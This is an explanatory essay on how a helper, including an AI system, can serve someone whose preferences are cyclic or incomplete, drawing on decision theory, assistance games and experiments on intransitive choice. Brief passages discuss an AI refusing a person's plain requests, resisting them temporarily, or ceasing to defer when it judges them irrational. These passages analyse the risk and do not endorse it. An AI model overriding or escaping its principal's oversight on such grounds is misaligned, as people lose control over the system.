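# How to help a person whose preferences are incoherent

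## What incoherent preferences are and why they trouble a helper

A diner who picks curry over pizza, pizza over salad and salad over curry has incoherent preferences, because no single ranking of the three dishes fits all of those choices. Economists and philosophers have long studied such patterns, mostly to decide whether they are irrational. The patterns also raise a practical problem for anyone who acts on another person's behalf, such as a waiter, a carer, a financial adviser or an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Such a helper usually tries to give the person what they want most. The helper can't do that for this diner, because whichever dish the helper brings, the diner would have picked another over it.

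The difficulty becomes exact once one tries to give each dish a score, written u, such that the diner always picks the dish with the higher score. The three choices require:

- u(curry) > u(pizza)
- u(pizza) > u(salad)
- u(salad) > u(curry)

Suppose a person prefers curry to pizza, pizza to salad, and salad to curry. No set of scores can match all three preferences, because if curry scores above pizza and pizza above salad, curry must also score above salad. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) makes the same argument with onions, pineapple and mushrooms as pizza toppings, and uses it to introduce the money pump, a series of trades that a person accepts one by one, only to end up with what they started with and less money.

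### Terms and the basic result

An *option* is anything the person could end up with, here a dish. An *option set* is the options available on one occasion, and the *full set* is every option a helper could offer. A *choice* is what the person takes from an option set. It is a *pairwise choice* if the set has two options and a *full-set choice* if the set is the full set. The diner's record contains four choices.

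| Option set | The diner picks |
|---|---|
| curry, pizza | curry |
| pizza, salad | pizza |
| salad, curry | salad |
| curry, pizza, salad | curry |

A *utility function* assigns a number to each option so that the person always picks the option with the highest number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states that, for a finite set of options, a utility function exists exactly when the person's preferences are complete and transitive. *Completeness* means that, for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. *Transitivity* means that if the person finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then they also find A at least as good as C.

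One direction of the proof scores each option by the number of options it is at least as good as, including itself. When preferences are complete and transitive, these scores always match them, since a better option's count includes everything in a worse option's count, and more. The diner finds curry at least as good as itself and pizza, so curry scores two. Pizza and salad also score two. Equal scores would mean that the diner is indifferent between the three, which contradicts every pairwise choice the diner has made.

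Completeness can also fail. A person's preferences are *incomplete* when they neither prefer one of two options nor are indifferent between them. Their choices alone may not reveal this, because someone who has to pick will pick something even without judging either option better. Preferences are therefore always complete if "preference" simply means what a person picks, but they can be incomplete if it means a judgement that one option is better.

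The result so far concerns pairs, but the lecture notes *Choice, Preferences and Utility* give two conditions for choices from larger sets. Together, they hold exactly when one ranking reproduces a person's choices from every subset of a finite set. Property alpha requires that an option picked from a large set remain a pick in any smaller set that contains it. Property beta requires that if a person would accept either of two options from a small set, they accept both or neither from any larger set that contains it. The diner breaks alpha by choosing curry from all three dishes but salad when pizza is off the menu. This is *set-dependence*, in which a choice between two options changes with what else is on offer.

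A *preference cycle*, a loop of pairwise choices like the diner's, always leads to set-dependence. If the diner had picked pizza from the full set, that choice would have conflicted with choosing curry over pizza. Set-dependence can also occur without a cycle, as when a person ranks every pair consistently but still picks the second-best dish from a menu of three.

The order of a helper's questions then starts to matter. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes path independence as a usual minimal requirement of rationality. It means that narrowing down part of the menu first should not change the final pick. Suppose a waiter asks the diner to choose between two dishes, then between the winner and the third. If the waiter begins with curry and salad, the diner ends up with pizza. Beginning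 with pizza and salad leads to curry, and beginning with curry and pizza leads to salad. The waiter can therefore bring about any of the three meals while respecting every choice the diner makes.

### What assistance games assume

Much of the formal theory of AI helpers uses the *assistance game*, a model in which a helper tries to maximise a person's utility function without knowing at first what it is. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues set it up as a game between a human and a robot who receive the same reward. A parameter, θ, determines how much reward each outcome brings. The human knows θ from the start, but the robot has only a probability distribution over θ, which it revises as it watches the human act.

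In one example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ, a number between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human makes two items in any mix, and then the robot makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Ninety paperclips are worth 90θ, while the mixed batch is worth 50 whatever θ is. The robot should therefore make only paperclips if its average estimate of θ is above 5/9, only staples if it is below 4/9, and the mixed batch in between. The human's two items matter mainly because the robot can use them to estimate θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, for the best joint play, the robot needs to know only the current state of the world and its own belief about θ.

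All of this assumes that there is a θ to have beliefs about. Later work has relaxed many other assumptions. *AssistanceZero* (2025) moved from games with around ten possible goals to one with about 10^400. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still assumes that the human knows the objective and the robot does not. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows preferences to change from round to round, provided that nature fixes the whole sequence before play begins. That would suit a diner whose tastes drift over the years, but not one whose choice depends on the menu, because the helper may write the menu after play has begun.

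Suppose a helper initially treats the six possible strict rankings of the dishes as equally likely and assumes that the diner never errs. When the diner chooses curry over pizza, the helper rules out three rankings. When the diner then chooses pizza over salad, only one ranking remains, with curry first and salad last, and the helper is certain of it. But then the diner chooses salad over curry, which rules out that ranking too. The helper can no longer use Bayes' rule to update its probabilities, because doing so would require dividing by zero.

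Practical systems avoid the collapse by allowing for mistakes. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the most common model, Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability that a person picks an option is proportional to exp(βu), where u is the option's expected utility and β measures how reliably the person picks the best one. If the helper sees each of the diner's pairwise choices a hundred times, the best-fitting utilities under this model are all equal. The helper concludes that the diner picks at random, even though the diner's choice from each pair never changed. If the helper also sees the choices from the full set, curry gets the highest estimated utility, and the helper expects the diner to pick curry over salad more often than not, which the diner never does. More data won't fix this. The model also assumes that the relative odds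 of curry and salad stay the same whether or not pizza is on the menu, so it can't represent preferences that depend on which options are available.

The misreading can also affect whether a helper defers, because that depends on how rational it takes the person to be. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a helper will always remain under the supervision of a fully rational person, but if the person's rationality is limited, it will do so only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about what the person wants. They also prove that a person who has to choose between incomparable options will look irrational to the helper, since the person may pick at random and reverse the choice next time. To address this, they represent the person by several utility functions and let the person choose more than one option. This handles incomplete preferences well, but it cannot produce the diner's cycle,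 in which a single dish wins each time, because every function would have to give the same impossible ranking.

*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) makes a related point about the data developers use to train AI systems. If someone had no preference between Lisbon and Barcelona, a record that they chose Lisbon reveals nothing about their values. *The Specification Trap* (2025) identifies the general gap in assistance games, which is that uncertainty about which utility function a person has is different from uncertainty about whether they have one.

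### Whether one can help someone without a coherent goal

If a person has no utility function to maximise, it is unclear whether "helping" them still means anything definite. Commenters under *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, a 2019 forum post, discussed the claim that nobody can fully align an AI system with inconsistent preferences. One was inclined to agree but also to ask "why not?" This commenter asked in what sense a system would be misaligned with someone whose preferences were absurdly cyclical if it imitated them perfectly, perhaps with faster thinking and more information.

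The reply first distinguished helping a person from imitating them. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had pointed out, a robot that serves a coffee drinker should make coffee without coming to want it. The respondent then proposed two other tests of alignment, which were whether the system disobeys requests that it understands and could carry out, and whether it fights the person. Inconsistent preferences cause trouble on both tests. A helper that forces the diner's choices into a consistent ranking of curry, then pizza, then salad will eventually have to refuse a plain request for salad instead of curry. The respondent allowed that a system might be right to resist someone temporarily, for instance under a severe delusion, but wanted the reasoning that could justify this to be firmly stated in advance and held to a high standard.

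*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) gives another argument against imitation. People often choose in cycles even though they fully agree that preferences ought to be transitive, so a system that copies them reproduces an oversight and neglects their actual interests. The argument is good when people would disown the cycle once they noticed it, but it doesn't apply to a diner who looks at all four choices and stands by them. Imitation also has a more mundane limit, since a helper that could copy the diner's picks perfectly would still have to decide which dishes to put on the menu.

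In a different exchange, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that "help X" means something only if one views X as pursuing some goal. Another participant offered a tree as a counterexample. One can give it water and nutrients, clean parasites off its bark and cut away dead branches, yet it is doubtful that a tree has goals. Shah answered that these acts count as help because a tree by default takes in water and produces fruit and seeds, and the gardener makes it more successful at that. For a country, money and military power are useful for nearly any goal it might have. The other participant still found it more plausible to do without goals entirely than to fit everything to a model that often fits poorly.

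The two positions are closer on the practical question than this suggests. Shah accepted that an AI system that literally played the optimal strategy of an assistance game would deserve the criticism, mainly because the game assumes a fixed reward function and people change. But Shah thought that someone who wants to help a roughly goal-directed being should be able to add some value without doing massive harm. A helper could do quite a lot for the diner in this way, such as providing a clean kitchen, a fair bill and food that does not make them ill, but this would not settle the choice between curry and salad.

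Zhi-Xuan and colleagues find it unclear what alignment with a person means once that person's preferences conflict across contexts. They propose that a general-purpose assistant should instead conform to the normative ideal of a good assistant. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* objects that norms for a role can also conflict in ways that leave no best answer. The proposal arguably still helps, because a helper can have a policy for the diner without first discovering a ranking, but someone has to specify what a good assistant does when no ranking exists.

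### People who have yet to learn what they want, and people who never will

Sometimes a person just needs more time to work out how they rank their options. In 2025 a researcher working on assistance games described two kinds of *principal* (the person on whose behalf the helper acts) who don't know their own reward function. *Inexperienced* principals can learn it as accurately as they like, given enough time and effort. *Irresolute* principals never learn it well enough, because they remain uncertain, cannot get close to the truth, or have too little time and effort to spare.

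The inexperienced principal poses no new theoretical problem. They learn first, for example by tasting a curry they have never tried, and then the ordinary assistance game begins. For irresolute principals, the researcher was still looking for limits on how much worse the outcomes become as the principal's error grows. The researcher tentatively advised such principals to avoid teaching the helper to optimise too sharply, and to convey a range of possible reward functions instead of one best guess.

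Both categories assume that the principal has a true reward function but does not know it, and there may not be one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) observes that some gaps in a person's preferences can close in only one way, typically once the person learns or reflects more, while others could close in several ways, with nothing yet to determine which. Others never close, as when someone cannot say whether they would prefer the death of a friend or of two acquaintances. Only the first kind of gap matches the inexperienced principal. If the diner's cycle disappears after a few meals, inexperience was the cause. If they have eaten all three dishes for years and still choose in a circle, neither category describes them, and a helper who waits for the true ranking to emerge will wait indefinitely.

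### Why finer descriptions do not solve the problem

Redescribing the options can make the diner's preferences coherent without changing any choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher John Broome argues that the desirability of a fully specified option should not depend on what it is compared to. If the context affects how a person sees an option, the option's description should include that context. "Salad" then becomes "salad when curry was refused", which is a different option from "salad when pizza was refused", and the cycle disappears because no option occurs in it twice.

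The method gives the diner nine options: two for each of the three pairs and three for the full menu. A utility function that assigns 1 to the four options the diner picked and 0 to the five they passed over fits the record perfectly. The method's flaw is that it would fit any other record equally well, including one in which the diner made the opposite choice every time. If soup is added to the menu, every dish on the new menu is a new option without a score, and the four old choices can't be used to predict what the diner will pick. The scores also don't help with deciding what to offer, since "curry when pizza was refused" and "salad when curry was refused" both score 1 and the diner has never had to choose between them.

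Some redescriptions are informative. Perhaps the diner feels greedy taking curry when salad is the only alternative, but not when pizza is also available. The context then changes something the diner cares about, and a helper can act on it. Broome's position requires a difference of this kind. Whether one exists is a question of fact about the diner, so relabelling the options can't settle it.

### Five fallbacks

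A helper that finds no ranking behind a person's choices has five main strategies. It can ask the person, for instance by showing the diner all four choices and asking which they would revise. It can offer what the person would choose from all the options, either by taking the full-set choice directly or by using the unambiguous choice relation, which ranks X above Y only if the person never chooses Y when X is available. It can judge outcomes by experienced utility, which is how good or bad they feel to the person living them, rather than by what the person chose. It can leave the choice to the person and accept the opportunity criterion, under which a helper is judged by the options the person has, whatever they then choose. Finally, it can stop looking for the best option and only try to avoid harm.

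## Checking that the choices are incoherent, and finding the cause

Before using any of these strategies, a helper should check that the person's choices are really incoherent. People misread menus and point at the wrong line, so someone with an ordinary ranking will sometimes produce the diner's cycle by accident. If the cycle is real, the helper also needs to know its cause, because different causes call for different responses. Asking again is enough if the diner slipped, but it won't help a diner who feels torn between health and pleasure.

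### How often a coherent person seems to choose in a cycle

Suppose a person ranks curry above pizza and pizza above salad, but picks the lower dish from each pair with probability e, independently of the other pairs. One round of the three pairs can then produce a cycle in two ways:

- The person errs only on curry and salad. This gives the diner's own cycle, with probability (1 − e)²e.
- The person gets curry and salad right but errs on both other pairs. This gives the same cycle in reverse, with probability e²(1 − e).

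The total is e(1 − e)[(1 − e) + e], which simplifies to e(1 − e). If the person errs one time in five, this is 0.2 × 0.8 = 16%, so about one coherent person in six would look incoherent after a single round.

Asking about each pair repeatedly makes a false cycle less likely. If the helper asks five times and takes the majority answer, that answer is wrong only when at least three of the five are wrong. The probability of this is 10e³(1 − e)² + 5e⁴(1 − e) + e⁵, or about 5.8% at e = 0.2. Replacing e with 0.058 in the earlier formula gives a false-cycle probability of about 5.5%.

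How much a helper should conclude from a cycle also depends on how common real cycles are. Suppose one diner in ten has a real cycle and errs at the same rate as everyone else. If a single round shows a cycle, the chance that it is real is 27%. If the majority answers from five rounds show a cycle, the chance rises to 63%. Five rounds take fifteen questions, which is too many for a waiter to ask, but perhaps not for an adviser who manages someone's savings for years.

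Repetition helps only if the person picks the dish they rank higher more often than not. Suppose a photograph makes the salad look so good that the person picks it over curry six times in ten, despite ranking curry higher. The more often the helper asks, the more likely it is that the majority answers will form a cycle. The repeats also have to be independent. A person who remembers their last answer may give it again to seem consistent, so experimenters scatter the repeats among unrelated questions.

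### Whether people really have preference cycles

The best-known evidence comes from an experiment that the psychologist Amos Tversky published in 1969. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) describes the design and the long argument that followed. Tversky used five lotteries, each with a slightly smaller prize and a slightly better chance of winning than the one before. He predicted that people would ignore the small difference in odds between neighbouring lotteries and take the bigger prize, but would take the better odds when choosing between the first and the last.

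Eighteen students took a pretest, and Tversky kept the eight whose answers tended to cycle. They then chose from each of the ten possible pairs of lotteries 20 times, over five weekly sessions, and played one of their chosen lotteries for real money at the end of each session. Five of the eight significantly violated *weak stochastic transitivity*, which requires that someone who picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, also picks A over C at least half the time. Because Tversky selected for this tendency, we can infer little from the result about how common cycles are.

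The finding is disputed even for these eight. Iverson and Falmagne found an error in Tversky's statistical test in 1985, and their corrected version left only one significant violation. Ranyard and colleagues used more accurate methods and found three.

A different objection is that a person can violate weak stochastic transitivity without ever having a cyclical preference. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives the example of an academic whose student offers two possible meeting places at a time. The academic always picks the nearer one, but teaches in a different building on each of three days, so which place is nearer depends on the day. Over many weeks, the majority choices form a cycle. Yet on any one day the academic ranks the places by distance, and a ranking by distance cannot be cyclical.

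The same thing could happen to the diner. Suppose they rank the dishes curry, pizza, salad on Mondays; pizza, salad, curry on Wednesdays; and salad, curry, pizza on Fridays. They will then pick curry over pizza, pizza over salad, and salad over curry, each two-thirds of the time.

Any single ranking agrees with at most two of the diner's three pairwise choices, so the frequencies of those choices can add up to at most two, however the diner mixes rankings. This limit is called the *triangle inequality*. The weekly pattern above adds up to exactly two. A diner who makes the same three choices every time reaches three, which no mixture of rankings can explain.

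Regenwetter and colleagues applied this stricter test to Tversky's data and, according to Ranyard and colleagues, found that mixtures of coherent rankings fitted at least six of the eight participants. They also tested 107 sets of group data and found four significant violations, about as many as chance would produce. The group data are weak evidence, because combining people with different tastes moves the choice frequencies towards one-half, and the triangle inequality always holds when every frequency lies between one-third and two-thirds.

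Other analyses suggest that the cycles are real. Ranyard and colleagues report that Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober, using Bayesian methods, found strong evidence against weak stochastic transitivity for six of Tversky's eight participants and against the triangle inequality for three. Across four later experiments with the same kind of lotteries, about a quarter of participants showed strong evidence against the triangle inequality. Researchers also disagree about whether Tversky's result replicates. Ranyard and colleagues list several successful replications, while *Risky decision making* lists attempts that did not reproduce the pattern.

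Breaking the triangle inequality does not prove that a person's preferences are cyclical either, because the person may make more errors on some pairs than others. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) gives the example of someone with one fixed ranking who errs 5% of the time on two pairs and 25% of the time on the third. The three frequencies are 0.95, 0.95 and 0.25, which add up to 2.15.

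Observing more choices of the same kind may not show whether a person's preferences are incoherent. Fosgerau and Rehbeck (2023), in *Nontransitive Preferences and Stochastic Rationalizability*, prove that a large class of models with cyclical preferences predicts the same choice frequencies as models with coherent preferences and some randomness. The main condition is a form of monotonicity, which implies that improving an option never makes people choose it less often. They conclude that researchers need another kind of data, such as how long people take to decide, to tell the two kinds of model apart.

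Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use decision times in this way. People decide more slowly and make more errors when they are close to indifferent, so errors tend to be slow. Suppose a diner picks curry more often than pizza among answers that took less than one second, among those that took less than two, and so on for every time limit. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that the diner must then prefer curry, provided that the errors average out to zero and that stronger preferences produce faster choices. The errors can otherwise take any form.

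They applied the test to two existing experiments with lotteries. In one, by Davis-Stober and colleagues, 60 people made 960 choices each. In the other, by Kalenscher and colleagues, 30 people chose from each of ten pairs 20 times while lying in a brain scanner. One of those 30 preferred a 41% chance of $400 to a 38% chance of $425, and the 38% chance of $425 to a 35% chance of $450, but preferred the 35% chance of $450 to the 41% chance of $400. The test confirmed all three preferences.

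| | Davis-Stober's data | Kalenscher's data |
|---|---|---|
| Possible loops of lotteries in which the test settled every preference | 21% | 54% |
| Share of those settled loops that were real cycles | 19% | 14% |
| Share of apparent cycles that the test confirmed | 19% | 40% |

The apparent cycles that the test did not confirm could be real or noise. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues call their evidence conclusive, and it is the strongest available, but it depends on the link between decision times and strength of preference. The lotteries in both experiments were also chosen to provoke cycles.

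Evidence about everyday goods is thinner. In *A population choice experiment for testing axioms of stochastic discrete choice*, McCausland, Marley and Davis-Stober (2024) asked 1,042 Canadians to choose from menus in 32 categories, including pizzas, films and flights. Each person saw only one menu per category, so the experiment cannot show whether any individual chose in a cycle. It does provide evidence about set-dependence, because the results across all categories favour *regularity*, the condition that adding an option never makes an existing option more popular. The diner breaks this condition by picking curry over salad only when pizza is also on the menu. If many people had chosen like the diner, and others had not cancelled them out, adding an option would have made some existing options more popular.

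McCausland and colleagues also point out that a group can choose in a cycle even when each member has a coherent ranking. Three diners with the three weekday rankings above would do so if they decided by majority vote. A helper that pools data from many customers may therefore find a cycle that no individual customer has.

On balance, some people have real preference cycles, at least among lotteries that researchers designed to produce them. A helper that sees an apparent cycle among meals or other ordinary goods should first suspect noise.

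### Measuring how incoherent a person is

A simple measure of incoherence is the smallest number of choices you have to discard for the rest to fit a single ranking. Economists call this the *Houtman–Maks score*, after the researchers who proposed it in 1985.

The diner scores one. Without the choice of salad over curry, the other three choices fit the ranking curry, pizza, salad. Discarding any other single choice fails:

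- Without curry over pizza, the remaining pairs put pizza first, which conflicts with picking curry from all three.
- Without pizza over salad, they put salad first, which conflicts with the same choice.
- Without the full-set choice, the cycle remains.

A score of one out of four is the highest possible on these menus, though it may sound mild. Of the 24 possible sets of answers, six fit a ranking, and discarding one choice makes each of the other 18 fit one too. Someone who picked dishes at random would score zero a quarter of the time and one the rest of the time. A helper needs more menus and a comparison with random choice to learn anything from the score.

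*On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021) describes an experiment in which 138 people chose from 50 menus of gift cards and could pick more than one option from each. Their incoherence scores averaged 10.8 and ranged from 0 to 28, while the lowest score among 10,000 simulated random choosers was 25. Gerasimou treated the 100 people who scored 15 or less as approximately coherent.

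The score counts every discarded choice equally, even if the person took their worst option rather than their second-best. It also does not show that a discarded choice was a mistake, although methods that follow a person's nearest coherent ranking treat it as one.

### What can cause a cycle

The simplest cause is a slip. The diner may have misheard the waiter, been tired, or not cared enough to think. Choices made by mistake tend to be slow, they usually disappear when the helper repeats the question, and people readily say they didn't mean them. If the diner sees all four choices together and says "I meant curry", the helper can correct the record and carry on.

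Framing is how the helper presents the options. The diner might take a salad labeled "fresh" but leave the same salad labeled "light". To detect this, the helper can change the wording or order of the menu while keeping the dishes the same. If the choice follows the wording, framing is at least part of the cause. Repeating the question more carefully won't remove the effect, because the same menu will push the diner the same way each time.

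People may also compare different pairs on different attributes, as Tversky expected with the lotteries. Suppose the diner likes the taste of curry best and salad least, and ignores differences of less than 300 calories. The curry has 900 calories, the pizza 750 and the salad 500. The diner picks curry over pizza and pizza over salad on taste, because the gaps are 150 and 250 calories. But the diner picks salad over curry, because that gap is 400 calories. A sign of this cause is that the person makes a series of small concessions that they would not make all at once. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found that the most frequent real cycles in their data had this form.

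Whether seeing the whole comparison changes the diner's mind may depend on how they make each choice. Someone who ignores small differences may choose differently after seeing the taste and calories of all three dishes side by side. But a cycle can also arise when someone weighs every difference and gives large ones disproportionate weight. The comparison may not change that person's mind, because they have already considered everything in it. Ranyard and colleagues compared the two accounts using Tversky's data and four later experiments. For about a fifth of all participants, the model in which people weigh every difference, with settings that allow cycles, fitted significantly better than the model in which they ignore small ones.

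If tastes have changed, the choices will vary with dates or circumstances. The diner may have wanted salad over curry in July and curry over pizza in December. The helper can test this by asking about all three pairs in one sitting, since a change over months cannot produce a cycle within ten minutes. Over a longer period, the helper can add up the frequencies of the three choices, because changing rankings alone cannot bring the total above two.

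Conflict between aims can produce a cycle that is entirely stable. Suppose the diner cares about taste, price and health, and ranks the dishes differently on each:

| Aim | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | curry | pizza | salad |
| Price | pizza | salad | curry |
| Health | salad | curry | pizza |

The diner may be picking whichever dish wins on more aims. In that case, curry beats pizza on taste and health, pizza beats salad on taste and price, and salad beats curry on price and health. When all three are available, each dish comes first on one aim, and the diner might use taste to break the tie and order curry. These two rules reproduce all four of the diner's choices. The diner will probably make the same choices next week and give the same reasons, so a helper that keeps asking will only confirm the cycle.

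### When the person cannot compare the options

Incomplete preferences are easy to mistake for errors, because most helpers and experiments require an answer. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, tested what happens when people don't have to choose. Participants saw 26 menus of two to five headsets. One group had to pick from every menu, while the other could select "I'm not choosing now" at a cost of £1 in one experiment and 50p in another. One participant in four won a headset they had chosen, so the choices had real consequences.

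Around a third of the people who could defer did so at least once, and those people deferred on nearly half of the menus. Across both experiments, 71% of people who could defer made choices that fitted a ranking when they did choose, compared with 57% of people who had to choose. The average Houtman–Maks scores were 0.65 and 0.88 respectively. The difference in the share of coherent people was statistically significant only when Costa-Gomes and colleagues combined the experiments.

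Part of the difference arises because people who defer make fewer choices and so have fewer chances to contradict themselves. Costa-Gomes and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the share of simulated random choosers who looked coherent on the same menus, which shrank the gap from 14 percentage points to about four. A further experiment with lotteries found no overall difference between the groups.

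The case for incomplete preferences is stronger among people who find decisions hard. Costa-Gomes and colleagues gave all their participants a questionnaire about indecisiveness. Among the most indecisive third, 47% were coherent when they had to choose and 78% when they could defer. Among the most decisive third, the figures were 70% and 72%. People who could defer made fewer choices, and these percentages are not corrected for that, but it would not obviously explain why coherence rose so much more among indecisive people. For over 80% of the people who deferred, a model in which people choose an option only if it beats all the others, and otherwise defer, described their behaviour better than utility maximisation did.

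Some of the incoherence among people who had to choose may have come from inexperience. Their odds of making an inconsistent choice fell by about 5% with each new menu, even though they received no new information about the headsets. People seem to work out what they want partly by choosing, so a helper should give early answers less weight.

Benavoli and colleagues proved that forced choices between incomparable options look irrational, and their result applies here. Suppose the diner cannot compare any two of the three dishes and effectively tosses a coin for each pair. A cycle then appears in a quarter of all rounds. Taking the majority of five answers for each pair doesn't lower that rate, because the majority is as random as a single answer. To the helper, the diner seems to keep making errors at the same rate, although the diner has made none.

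Benavoli and colleagues point out that developers usually collect data for training language models this way, by asking people which of two answers is better without letting them say that they cannot compare the two. A helper that takes someone to be irrational has less reason to defer to them, so a person could lose influence over the helper merely because it never gave them the option of not choosing.

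A helper can avoid much of this by accepting "either" and "I can't say" as separate answers, since "either" suggests indifference and "I can't say" suggests incomparability. Indifference is common. In Gerasimou's experiment, 83% of the approximately coherent people were indifferent between at least two options. To tell indifference from incomparability, the helper can improve one option slightly, for example by adding a free drink to the curry. Someone who was indifferent between curry and salad should now take the curry, but someone who could not compare them may still be unable to choose.

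### Why choices alone cannot separate aims from errors

To use any of these signs, we have to judge which choices reflect what the person wants. The diner's four choices show how much depends on that judgement. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (Akgün and Gerasimou, 2026) uses this same pattern as an example and shows that three established models of imperfect choice can explain it perfectly. Applied to the dishes, the three explanations are as follows.

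| What the diner wants, from best to worst | What gets in the way |
|---|---|
| curry, pizza, salad | The diner overlooks curry when salad is the only alternative. |
| salad, curry, pizza | The diner rules out salad whenever pizza is available. |
| pizza, salad, curry | The diner overlooks pizza whenever curry is available, and overlooks salad too when all three are on the menu. |

Each explanation puts a different dish first, and all three fit the four choices exactly. Akgün and Gerasimou count 29 such explanations across the three models.

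Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a much more general result in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018). They divide a person into a *reward function*, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner*, which represents how the person turns those wants into actions. Someone watching the person sees only the actions, and many combinations of planner and reward function lead to the same ones. For the diner, these include:

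- a perfect planner with a reward function that favours whatever the diner picks from each menu;
- a planner that always does the worst possible thing, with the opposite reward function;
- a planner that follows fixed habits, with a reward function that values every outcome equally.

Watching the diner for longer cannot rule out any of these explanations, because they all predict the same choices from every menu. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem either. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour, and the three above contain little else, so they are close to the simplest possible. A realistic account must also specify which parts of the diner's behaviour come from tastes and which from mistakes, which usually makes it more complex.

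A helper therefore needs an assumption that does not come from the person's choices. Armstrong calls this a *normative assumption*, because it determines which parts of a person's behaviour count as expressing what they want. It can be short even when the person's wants are complicated. For example, a helper might assume that the wording of a menu doesn't affect what a diner wants, or that a choice the diner endorses after reflection counts for more than one they disown.

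Additional evidence helps only when combined with such an assumption. Decision times, for example, are useful if quick choices reflect preferences better than slow ones. This is plausible for lotteries but less so for someone trying to change their diet, who may reach for curry out of habit and choose salad only after some thought. A helper that treated slow choices as errors would discard the choice the diner had thought about. Whoever builds the helper should state the assumption so that the diner and others can object to it.

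### From cause to strategy

The table lists the strategy that suits each cause. There may be more than one cause, and a helper that cannot tell which ones apply should start with the easiest test, which is usually to show the person their choices and ask about them.

| Cause | Typical sign | Strategy it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | The choice was slow, changes on repetition, and the person disowns it | Ask the person again |
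| Framing | The choice follows the wording or order of the same options | Ask with both descriptions in view; if the wording still decides, go by what the person enjoys |
| Attention to different attributes | The person accepts several small concessions but rejects their total | Offer what the person would choose from all the options, with every attribute visible |
| Changed tastes | The choices from any one occasion fit a ranking | Ask about current tastes, or leave the choice to the person on the day |
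| Conflict between aims | The person repeats the cycle and stands by the reasons for each choice | Leave the choice to the person |
| Incomplete preferences | The person defers when possible, and a small improvement does not settle the choice | Leave the choice to the person; if the helper must act, avoid harm |

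## Asking the person

Asking is often the easiest way to find out why the diner's choices form a cycle. The helper can ask which option the diner wants now, which rule the diner's choices should follow, or how to resolve a conflict the helper has noticed.

### Three things to ask

The helper can ask the diner about an option: "Which of these three would you like tonight?" The diner says curry, as in the record, and the helper brings it. That settles tonight's meal, but not tomorrow's if the kitchen runs out of pizza, because the diner then picks salad.

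Asking about a rule can guide more choices than asking about a single pair of dishes. For example, the helper could ask, "If you'd take curry over pizza, and pizza over salad, should I always bring you curry rather than salad?" If the diner agrees, the helper can set aside the choice of salad over curry and apply the same rule to new dishes. But people may agree to a rule in the abstract without noticing what they would give up by following it.

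To ask about a conflict, the helper shows the diner the record: "You took curry over pizza, pizza over salad, and salad over curry. Would you change any of these, or keep all three?" Suppose the diner replies, "Salad on weekdays, curry at weekends." If the diner picked salad over curry on a Wednesday and made the other choices on a Saturday, there is no cycle, because the Saturday choices fit the ranking curry, pizza, salad, and salad comes first on Wednesdays. The helper still doesn't know whether to bring curry or pizza if the salad runs out on a Wednesday, but one more question would settle that.

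Redescribing the options can make any record look coherent, so the helper should check this reply against the dates. If the diner made all four choices on the same evening, the days of the week can't explain them. The helper can still use the reply as an instruction for future meals and to predict what the diner will order next Wednesday.

### What people do when they see the conflict

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked 110 people, mostly students, about rules and conflicts. They first showed each person a series of rules, with coloured circles standing for unnamed lotteries. For each rule, people decided whether to have it determine their choices or to choose for themselves, and the decision could affect their pay. Someone who selected transitivity and then chose lottery A over B and B over C could automatically receive A instead of C.

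Everyone then chose between lotteries that had led people to break these rules in earlier experiments. Finally, they saw each conflict between a rule they had selected and their choices. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or change nothing.

| Rule | People who wanted it | Conflicts in which people changed their choices to fit | Conflicts in which people dropped the rule | Conflicts people left alone |
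|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 83% | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Property alpha: a pick from a large set stays the pick in a smaller one | 83% | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Consistency: make the same choice each time | 85% | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Dominance: take the lottery with the better chance of beating any given amount | 90% | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Independence: mixing the same third lottery into both options changes nothing | 83% | 34% | 16% | 47% |
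| Branch independence: replacing a part that both options share changes nothing | 82% | 55% | 0% | 41% |

In the few remaining conflicts, people changed both the rule and their choices, or changed their choices but still broke the rule. Across all six rules, people changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of conflicts and dropped the rule in 13%.

People might have accepted any rule an experimenter offered, so Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each one. The opposite of transitivity is the diner's pattern: if you take A over B and B over C, you take C over A. Only 11% of people wanted to follow it. Their choices conflicted with it in 22 cases. Nobody simply changed their choices to fit it, and in half the cases people dropped the rule.

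Wanting a rule did not help people follow it. Of those who selected transitivity, 43% broke it at least once. Across all the rules, people broke those they had selected 30% of the time and those they had not 24% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. A diner who agrees that choices should be transitive may therefore still choose in a circle, and the helper has to show them the actual conflict to learn which side they would give up.

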